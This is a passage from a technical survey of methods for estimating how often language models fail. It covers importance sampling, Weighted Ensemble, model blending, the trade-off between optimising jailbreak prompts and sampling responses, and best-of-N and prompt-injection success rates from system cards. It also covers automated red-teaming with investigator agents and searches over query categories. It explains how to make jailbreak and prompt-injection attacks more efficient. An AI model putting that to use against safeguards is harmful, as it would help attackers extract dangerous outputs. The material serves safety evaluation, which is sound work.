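Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial responses look safe and ten look risky. The tester redraws 500 from each group. The risky group had a total weight of 0.01, so each of its 500 redrawn members has a weight of 0.00002. If 1% of them go on to fail, the tester sees five failures and estimates a failure rate of 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. Without the redrawing, the tester would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure in the risky group.

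The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because redrawing preserves each group's total weight on average and the original model generates every token. Poor grouping only makes the estimates vary more. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's score is a poor basis for grouping early on, when a partial response contains little to judge. The best versions of their method grouped early text by the model's activations and used the judge's score later.

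The researchers tested Weighted Ensemble on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, counting toxic stories as failures. For one prompt, counting the toxic stories among about a million gave a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of Weighted Ensemble, with 14,336 stories per run, averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the rate itself, so a single run would have given an unreliable estimate. By the researchers' measure, the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With the judge's score alone, it was less than half as efficient.

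Liu and colleagues report that Weighted Ensemble also beat Angell's estimator. Applying their efficiency measure to their results for that estimator gives about 0.6, which would make it worse than plain sampling on this prompt. A second test suggests that they didn't have Angell's method working as intended. On a disinformation request to Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave harmful responses 2.59% of the time and the version used for Angell's method 2.34%. That version should have given them considerably more often if the method was working.

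In that test, Weighted Ensemble's estimates averaged 2.23%, compared with 1.79% for Angell's method, but they varied from run to run about as much as plain sampling's would have with the same 1,024 responses. The gain over plain sampling was clearer on requests about illegal goods, where the failure rate was only 0.25%. The estimates there varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would have, although this rests on only five runs.

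Leaving the model unaltered has the advantage that testers can reuse the responses if they change the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, the count rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The best estimate from reused Weighted Ensemble samples was 28.5, while reused samples from Angell's method gave 12.1. A proposal aimed at severe failures seldom draws milder ones. Mixing in the original model leaves some chance of drawing them, so the reused estimate can stay unbiased, but a typical run will miss many of them.

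Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also use the original model for all the writing, but revise complete texts instead of managing partial ones. Their method cuts a response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version according to a numerical score for the behaviour under study. It always accepts a higher score, and accepts a lower one with probability

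e^(b × (new score − old score))

The setting b controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model writes each new ending in the usual way, so the tester needs only the responses and their scores. Runs with ten values of b cover the range from ordinary texts to extreme ones, and a statistical method combines the results into probabilities under the original model.

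The researchers studied an 8-million-parameter model, also trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it produced text that was very hard to read. They generated about 400 million tokens with their method and the same number by plain sampling for comparison. Their method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could measure. Some were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, although the model had assigned the repetition a high probability.

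These estimates become exact only as the runs grow very long. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of revisions, some estimates for the most extreme texts changed by nearly 100%, so they regard those as probably right only to the order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with somewhat more computing than their own method used. The revision process also needs a score that changes gradually, because a judge's yes-or-no verdicts could not guide the revisions until a failure had already occurred.

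### Blending two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a 2026 method, estimates a rare failure rate by measuring the rate where failures are common and extending the trend. The tester blends the original model with a less safe version by combining the scores that the two give each token before the softmax. The tester makes a series of these blends and counts failures in those that fail often enough to measure with about 100 responses. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to fall in a nearly straight line as the original model's share of the blend rises, so the tester extends the line to 100% to estimate the original model's rate.

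If a response depended on a single choice between a failure token and a refusal token, the logarithm of the odds of failure would follow an exactly straight line. For longer responses, the straight line is only an empirical pattern, and it can break down when there are several ways to fail. Suppose the strongly pushed copy in the earlier example is the less safe model, and each kind of response is a single token. In the blends that fail often enough to measure, almost all failures are blunt compliance. Extending a line through these blends would give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, and sampling more responses from the same blends would not correct the error.

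In a test on Qwen 3 4B, extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. However, the test measured how well it could separate requests that failed at least once in 100,000 responses from requests that never did, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same result. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling tested drew from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

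Blending can also involve a second model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model's token scores before and after a round of training and amplifies the difference. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The trained model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 responses. Amplifying the difference raised the rate to about once in 30.

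Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, presents this as a way to discover unwanted behaviour and warns that the amplified rate overstates how common it is. Amplified rates don't give a reliable ranking either, because amplification multiplied the rate of harmful responses by anywhere from 10 to 300. In principle, a tester could weight the amplified responses and use importance sampling. But in that experiment, the software discarded the least likely tokens before each draw, which could have excluded some responses that the trained model itself would give.

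### What each method needs

The table lists what a tester needs to use each method and how thoroughly the method has been tested. Resource requirements are for one prompt, or for one event on one prompt.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the tests | Bias | Lowest rates checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Parameters | 500 to 1,000 responses, after choosing settings | None if the copy can produce every failure | About 10⁻⁴ |
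| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Parameters and a training signal | 38,400 responses for training, then 128 or more | None if the copy can produce every failure | 10⁻⁹, for chosen words |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses; activations for the best results | 1,024 to 14,336 responses | None, however the tester forms groups | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Revising whole texts (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to rewrite endings, and a gradual score | About 8 million responses | Shrinks as runs grow longer | About 10⁻⁵ |
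| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token scores from two models | About 100 responses per blend | Unknown size if the line bends | About 10⁻⁵, for sorting requests only |
| Model diff amplification (Goodfire) | Token scores before and after training | Fewer responses than plain sampling needs to find a failure | Gives no estimate of the original rate | Not applicable |

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read responses can count failures on a fixed prompt only by plain sampling. Weighted Ensemble can run on a judge's score alone, and the revision method needs no token probabilities, but both require a service that lets the tester supply the beginning of a response and have the model continue it.

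Plain sampling can also take the least computing for someone with full access. One event that Yang and colleagues studied, three common words appearing in a set order, had a probability of about 1 in 400. Their trained copy needed 96 responses to estimate this probability to within a factor of ten, while plain sampling needed 1,156. But with training included, the trained copy took about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling.

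## How should effort be divided between finding prompts and sampling responses?

A tester with a fixed amount of computing has to divide it between improving prompts and sampling more responses to the prompts already in hand. Beyer and colleagues look for the division that produces the most harmful response. They found that existing attacks use almost all their computing on the prompt and sample far too few responses.

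### What a better prompt costs

Beyer and colleagues ran five existing attacks on four open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, two of which had extra defences. The attacks tried to make the models comply with the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. All five attacks improve a prompt step by step, and they are usually tested on one greedy response to the final prompt. The researchers instead saved the prompt from every step and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7. They could then calculate what different divisions of the budget between improving prompts and sampling responses would have achieved.

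The table gives the compute used by one improvement step, measured in arithmetic operations, as a multiple of the compute used by one 256-token response. The other columns give the share of goals on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in responses | Success with 1 response | Success with 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 45 | 21% | 52% |
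| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | 92 | 32% | 65% |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% | 68% |

(The raw costs in the paper's appendix give slightly different multiples, from about 26 to 420.)

A GCG run in this experiment took 250 steps and used as much compute as sampling 23,000 responses. Stopping two steps early would free enough compute to sample 184 more responses.

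With the same amount of computing, sampling more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Drawing 100 to 200 responses matched the harm from the usual setup with the least computing, in some cases only about a hundredth of what the usual setup needed. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most that the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. It made little difference whether they drew all the responses from the final prompt or spread them over earlier ones.

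A rough rule explains why sampling does so well. When p(x) is small, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n responses depends almost entirely on n × p(x), so an improvement step helps only if it raises p(x) by a larger factor than it reduces n. If the remaining budget covers 1,000 responses, a GCG step leaves enough for 908, so it has to raise p(x) by at least 10%. If the budget covers only 100, the step leaves enough for eight and has to raise p(x) more than twelvefold.

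If p(x) starts at one in a billion, though, sampling 1,000 responses is almost useless, so the tester has to improve the prompt first. Beyer and colleagues likewise expect robust models to need long optimisation before sampling becomes worthwhile.

The cost ratios come from small models that the researchers ran themselves. They would differ for a tester who pays a provider for each response or a human expert for each revision.

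### Fewer refusals, but no more harmful answers

Beyer and colleagues also examined how the improvement steps changed the responses, using a judge that scored each response from 0 to 1. The scores fell into three clusters: refusals below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As GCG improved a prompt, refusals became less common, but the harmful share of the other responses stayed almost constant on three of the four models.

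The elicitation probability is the product of two factors:

p(x) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful, given no refusal)

Optimising the prompt mainly made the model refuse less often. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time and 30% of its other responses are harmful, so the probability of a harmful response, p(x), is 0.015. If a better prompt cuts refusals to 50%, p(x) rises to 0.15. Even if the model never refused, p(x) would reach only 0.3, so a single response would usually not reveal the problem. With p(x) at 0.15, ten responses have an 80% chance of including at least one that is harmful.

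The researchers had expected REINFORCE-GCG to behave differently, because it uses a judge's feedback during the search and should favour prompts that lead to more harmful answers. But it produced nearly the same pattern, even when they used the same judge for the feedback and the final scores, and they don't know why.

Several of the attacks hardly improved their prompts. When the researchers sampled 50 responses to the prompt from each step, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently did better than their first prompt. AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates that already worked well on two of the models, which left little to improve. An attack that samples a response at every step can therefore appear to be improving its prompts when its success comes mostly from sampling more responses. A tester can check for this by using the same budget to sample responses to the first prompt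 repeatedly.

### Success after k attempts

If each response to a prompt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack success rate averages this quantity over many goals, and the result can be very different from what the formula gives for the average p. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.02. After 100 attempts, the success rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If half the prompts have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.02, but the success rate is half of 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 49%. Extra attempts don't raise the success rate when they go to prompts that never fail or have already failed once.

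The 49% applies to someone who repeats one prompt 100 times. If each attempt used a new prompt drawn at random from the same mixture, each would have a 0.02 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would again be 87%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also distinguishes repeated attempts on one harmful request from attempts on a new request each time.

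Real requests vary widely in p. Beyer and colleagues sent the 100 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, without any attack. The last column shows the results that would occur if every request had the same p.

| Responses per request | Requests with at least one success | If every request had p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 72% |
| 100 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 71% | almost 100% |

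The 2026 paper on Best-of-N sampling models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests without a success after k responses falls roughly as k^−α for large k, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B look much like this. The share without a success was 69% after ten responses, 44% after 100 and 29% after 1,000, so after each tenfold increase, about two thirds of the remaining requests still had no success.

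Differences in how failures are spread across goals can also reverse a ranking. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B seemed safer than Llama-3.1-8B with one response per goal (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%). Llama's failures were more concentrated on particular goals, while Gemma had a modest chance of failing on more of them. With only 100 goals, each gap is not much larger than its standard error, so the reversal could partly be noise. Angell and colleagues saw a similar reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on plain requests.

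The ranking of attacks can also depend on how many responses are sampled. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rephrases requests with DeepInception, which wraps them in fiction. Against the model Vicuna-7B, rephrasing succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 responses each, and DeepInception on 32% with one response each. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. They had also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

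More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. A language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. A cruder test, which counts any response without a phrase from a list of refusals as a success, gave 100%. With one response per request, both methods gave 0%. Some of the 100 responses were incoherent or off topic, and the crude test would count those as successes.

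Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that their judge had flagged. The flags were right 59% of the time for single greedy responses, and 54% of the time in runs where the judge had flagged only one of many responses. Correcting for these errors lowered their estimate of GCG's success rate on Gemma with 50 responses from 73% to 70%.

The correction is small because most successful runs contained several flagged responses, and it assumes that the judge's mistakes on them are independent. If the judge instead misread every response to a goal in the same way, the rate could be as low as 0.73 × 0.54, or 39%. That would still be well above the corrected rate for one response, which is 0.25 × 0.59, or 15%. (The paper's table has 20%, which doesn't match the method it describes.)

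Someone who wants a prompt to work every time needs a different measure. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, which has probability p^k. A prompt with p = 0.9 is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time.

### Attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates at several attempt counts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does so for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The security firm Gray Swan tested the models with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios.

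| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 5.8% of the time against Opus 5 and 8.6% against Fable 5. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. The row for Fable 5.1 is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At such a low rate, the chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the row is little help in judging how unevenly the risk is spread.

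The flattening is much clearer for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that failed more often. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

Anthropic also reports results for a stronger test, in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In 40 coding scenarios, 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 31 scenarios had at least one success. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. For each of the nine scenarios with no successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the chance of success per attempt, if the attempts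 were independent.

These figures describe the whole product more than the new model, Fable 5.1. A safety filter sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that model answered. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself without a failure.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank models differently. In 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer's graphical interface, the attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Against Opus 5 it succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Opus 5 therefore had the higher rate per attempt and Fable 5.1 the higher rate per scenario. Anthropic considers the difference per attempt indistinguishable from noise, and the difference between one scenario and two is no stronger evidence.

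With a strong enough attacker, the share of scenarios broken at least once stops being informative. In a harder version of the coding test, 91% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 19% against Claude Sonnet 5, both with extended reasoning turned on. Yet the attacker broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 36 on Sonnet 5, so the scenario counts barely reflect the almost fivefold difference in success rate per attempt.

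Percentages can also make a small test look precise. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the later test of the same kind had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the exact 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% rate is about 49% to 95%.

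Other developers report only the average success rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If every goal were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 98% of goals. If all the successes came from a tenth of the goals, that share could not exceed 10%. A reader can't tell from the average which case is closer to the truth.

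The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get 200 tries at a known target, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. But it also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. That attacker tries each user only once, and may need only a few of the thousand attempts to succeed.

### Measuring the chosen prompt again

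A tester who samples many prompts and reports the worst one will usually exaggerate how bad it is. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have p = 0.05 and the tester draws ten responses to each. The chance that a particular prompt shows at least four failures is about 0.00103. The chance that at least one of the thousand does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00103)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 64%

In nearly two thirds of such campaigns, the tester would find a prompt that seems to fail at least 40% of the time, eight times the true rate, although no prompt is worse than any other. The tester chose the prompt because its ten responses happened to be bad, so those responses can't give a fair estimate of p.

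The remedy is to draw new responses to the chosen prompt and ignore the old ones, as Angell and colleagues did with their worst rewrites. In this example, 100 new responses would contain about five failures.

Fresh responses also identify prompts that really are bad. Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts has p = 0.4 and the rest have p = 0.05. The bad prompt has a 62% chance of failing at least four times in ten, but on average about one of the other 999 will too. The tester can't tell those two prompts apart from ten responses each. With 50 new responses to each, the bad prompt would fail about 20 times, and the other prompt would fail two or three times.

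The first round can therefore serve as a filter. If the tester keeps every prompt with at least two failures in ten, the bad prompt has a 95% chance of being kept, and about 86 of the others will be kept too. Drawing 100 new responses to each prompt kept brings the total to roughly 18,700, compared with 100,000 for giving every prompt 100 responses. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that testers stop sampling from prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst.

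Selection bias returns in a milder form if the tester then reports the worst result from the second round. If 86 prompts each have p = 0.05, there is about a 63% chance that at least one shows 11 or more failures in 100 responses. The tester can remove this bias too by drawing a final set of responses for only the prompt they intend to report.

Stopping at the first failure causes a related error. If p(x) is 0.01 and the tester estimates it as one divided by the number of responses needed to get a failure, the estimate averages 0.047. To estimate p(x), the tester should choose the number of new responses before sampling them.

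### Choosing between two attackers

Testers also have to choose how to generate prompts. Jones and colleagues studied whether to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to write prompts meant to elicit dangerous information. The budget allowed either 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from Haiku or between a tenth and a hundredth as many from Sonnet. The aim was to find the prompt with the highest elicitation probability.

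The researchers took 100 to 1,000 trial prompts from each model and extrapolated from the worst ones to forecast the highest elicitation probability each model would reach if it got the whole budget. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and trial size, the forecasts were right about which model was better 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

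The improvement from 54% to 63% is modest, and the 223 combinations are not independent evidence because they reuse the same two writers. Many of the wrong choices made little difference, since the two models often did about equally well.

For their forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities, which many testers cannot do. A tester who could only count failures in ten responses per prompt would base the forecast on the highest counts among the trial prompts. Some of those counts would be high by chance, and this selection bias would inflate the forecast.

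Even with exact probabilities, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the number of prompts they covered. This bias may have favoured Haiku, because the same budget allows 10 to 100 times as many Haiku prompts, so its forecast has to extrapolate further beyond the trial.

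## How can a search be kept to prompts that people would send?

Jones and colleagues used ordinary language models to write their prompts, so the prompts at least resembled ordinary requests. An attacker model trained to cause failures can drift away from such requests. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an attacker with no special training wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% of them led to offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for getting offensive replies, with only a weak penalty for straying from ordinary text. After training, more than 40% of its questions led to offensive replies, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible".

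Those questions were at least readable, unlike the meaningless strings that gradient searches often produce. Several groups try to restrict the search to prompts that people might send, to avoid finding failures that no user will trigger.

### Penalising improbable prompts

The usual remedy is to choose a reference distribution R, which gives ordinary text a high probability, and to penalise the attacker for moving away from it. If the attacker draws its prompts from a distribution q, training tries to maximise

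average of log p(x) − b × average of log(q(x) / R(x)), with x drawn from q

The first average rewards prompts that cause failures. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q has moved from R, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the highest score is

q(x) ∝ R(x) × p(x)^(1/b)

When b is 1, the attacker draws each prompt in proportion to the failures it would cause if users' prompts followed R. A smaller b weakens the penalty and concentrates the search on the prompts on which the model fails most often. Suppose two prompts are equally common under R, and the model fails on the first 80% of the time and on the second 40%. The attacker draws the first twice as often as the second when b is 1, and 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as often when b is 0.1.

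If the penalty is weak, the attacker can therefore end up repeating one trick. *DiveR-CT* (2024) combines this kind of penalty with penalties for gibberish and for prompts that are too similar to each other.

### Training an investigator

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model they call an investigator. It receives a response that the tester wants to see and writes a prompt meant to produce it. The training has three stages:

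1. Run the target model on ordinary prompts, and train the investigator to guess each prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each new response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
3. Repeat the second stage, penalising prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have been likely to write.

The third stage was needed because some investigators learned mainly to prompt the target to repeat the desired text. The full objective also penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, so the target serves as the reference distribution R.

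The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench against Llama-3.1 8B, and on 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. They also elicited hallucinations 85% of the time. These rates measure how often the attacks succeeded, not how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

A fluent prompt can still be one that people are unlikely to send. Some of the investigators' jailbreaks asked for repetition or opened with a summary of the harmful text. These prompts are grammatical, but an ordinary user would not write them. For behaviours defined by a description, Li and colleagues also scored only the target's greedy response, which would miss most rare failures.

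### A lower bound on a rare behaviour

When failures are rare, an investigator has almost nothing to learn from, because a few responses to each prompt will seldom include one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes using a separate proposal model to write the responses, from which the researchers calculate a smoother reward called the propensity bound (PRBO).

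Chowdhury (2025), who helped develop it, describes the PRBO as a variational lower bound on the probability of a behaviour. The standard derivation of such a bound begins with a grade s(y) between 0 and 1 for how strongly response y shows the behaviour. The average grade for prompt x is

A(x) = Σ P(y | x) × s(y)

If every grade is 0 or 1, A(x) is the elicitation probability. As in importance sampling, the tester can rewrite the sum as an average over responses from a proposal q:

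A(x) = Σ q(y) × [P(y | x) × s(y) / q(y)]

The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives only 10. Applied to A(x), the inequality gives

log A(x) ≥ Σ q(y) × log[P(y | x) × s(y) / q(y)]

The right-hand side is the bound, which is high when the proposal produces responses that show the behaviour strongly and that the original model is also fairly likely to give. A grade of zero would make the bound minus infinity, so the judge must give even harmless responses a small positive grade.

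The two sides are equal only if the proposal draws responses in proportion to P(y | x) × s(y). The earlier model, for example, complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 responses, bluntly in a fifth of those cases and with a warning in the rest. Suppose that each kind of compliance is a single response with a grade of 1, and that every proposal always complies.

| Share of the proposal's responses that are blunt | Lower bound on the rate | True rate |
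|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 25% | 9.9 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 95% | 2.6 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 2 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |

A poor proposal can make the bound much too low, but no proposal can raise it above the true rate. So, barring sampling error and mistakes by the judge, a high bound is evidence that the behaviour is at least that common on the prompt. A low bound could mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal is poor, so it can't show that a prompt is safe.

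Importance sampling averages the same ratios without taking logarithms, so one response with a very large ratio can dominate the result. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of such responses, which makes the bound a steadier training signal. The investigator can then learn that a prompt with a bound of 1 in 10,000 is better than one with a bound of 1 in a million, even though neither would produce a failure in a short test.

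The bound combines how often the behaviour occurs with how strong it is, so an average grade of 0.01 could come from one flagrant response in 100 or from a faint trace of the behaviour in every response. Calculating the bound also requires the original model's token probabilities. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound on the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the trained agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

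### A catalogue of odd behaviour

In July 2026, a Transluce team that included four of the researchers behind the original investigators released *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of such failures. It lists more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some other patterns are dangerous, such as giving advice that encourages self-harm.

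The researchers searched for single prompts in two ways. One method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access.

Automated searches tend to exploit gaps in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To close such gaps, people labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts disagreed with the labels. They repeated this until the verdicts consistently matched the labels. This process was better suited to removing false positives than to finding failures that the judge had missed. The final judge was Gemma 4 31B, which is also one of the six models in the catalogue, so it may miss faults that it shares with the model under test.

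Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns, then sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Sampling new responses avoids most of the selection bias, but the rates still apply only to prompts that a search selected.

Some of the prompts also look as if a search had shaped them. The model Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who asked how to clean grout. A person could have written this harmless question, but it dwells on being on hands and knees and "getting so dirty". A plainer question about grout might never get that reply.

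### Searching over kinds of prompts

*WeirdChat* groups prompts after finding them, while *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches over groups from the start. Each group is a category described in words, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles. If many different queries in a category cause failures, a user can trigger a failure without using one exact wording.

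To learn what ordinary queries look like, the researchers collected 1.4 million of them from public datasets, of which the chat logs WildChat and LMSys supplied 85%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes, such as its topic, tone or format. From these descriptions, they trained one small model to generate realistic categories and another to write queries that fit a given category. They then scored a category as follows:

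1. The query generator writes 16 queries that fit the category.
2. The model under test answers each query once.
3. A judge scores how badly each answer breaks a chosen principle.
4. The average of the 16 scores is the category's score.

The 12 principles come from an early version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. They rule out, for example, racism, support for illegal activity, advocating AI supremacy, and claims to have a body or a childhood.

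The researchers tried two search algorithms. One, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category generator to produce higher-scoring categories. It leaves the query generator unchanged, so the search can't directly tune the wording of individual queries.

Query-category iteration requires no further training. It keeps the five highest-scoring query-answer pairs found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists five attributes that the queries share. The algorithm then tries 240 new queries, some from random categories and the rest from categories that combine some or all of those attributes. It updates the top five and repeats. Each run contains 15 of these searches, because a single search quickly settles on whatever it finds first.

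For comparison, the researchers also drew categories at random from the original category generator. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the model under test, enough for 6,400 random categories. The table shows the score of the best category each method found for GPT-4.1-Mini, averaged over three runs.

| Principle broken | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
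|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Higher scores mean worse violations, but the scale differs between principles, and a score can't be converted into a failure rate. Each judge was trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. If two answers differ by four points, the judge predicts a 98% chance that the higher-scoring one would be labelled worse.

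Both algorithms also beat random categories on all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B, and reinforcement learning beat iteration on 11 of them. Iteration did better when there were few queries. The numerical comparison covered four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B. The other three models, all versions of Claude, appear only in examples and follow-up tests.

The comparison allowed queries that openly asked for bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the algorithms find failures on innocent queries. In the best category that reinforcement learning found for abuse, the queries told GPT-4.1-Mini to be aggressive and included Spanish profanity. To find more surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too explicitly for a violation.

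With the filter, the search found a category of Russian queries that ask for a set number of Paris's drawbacks, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku portrayed migrants as a problem in 29% of its answers to these queries. The rate fell when the researchers changed any one attribute, for example by replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. They suspect that such odd combinations arise when a model learns accidental associations from separate sets of training data.

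A category's contribution to the overall failure rate is its share of all prompts multiplied by its own failure rate. If one prompt in ten million fitted the Paris category, a service with a billion prompts a day would receive 100 of them and fail on about 29. The experiment measured the category's failure rate but not its share of prompts.

The search also tends to reduce a category's share of use, because adding attributes usually raises the category's score. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced categories with ten or more attributes. If each attribute fits one in five of the queries that satisfy the previous ones, five attributes would leave about one query in 3,000, and ten would leave about one in ten million. A search that also rewarded share of use would favour broader descriptions, even if the model failed less often on the queries they cover.

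### Keeping the responses probable

Testers can face the same problem with responses, because a method that pushes a model towards failure may produce text that the model would almost never write by itself. *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) was an early attempt to control this by choosing how probable the sampled responses should be.

Their method draws tokens at an adjustable temperature and records the probability the model would have given each one at its normal temperature. From these probabilities it calculates a response's normalised probability, a kind of average over its tokens. It learns how the temperature affects that average, then varies the temperature to spread the responses across the levels the tester has chosen.

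In one test, Bell and Fonseca asked Llama-3-8B whether to ignore a court summons. Of 1,000 ordinary responses, six wrongly advised the user to ignore it. Spreading the responses evenly across probability levels gave 19 such failures, and concentrating them on low levels gave 28. The method therefore found three to five times as many failures, but this type of failure was not very rare to begin with.

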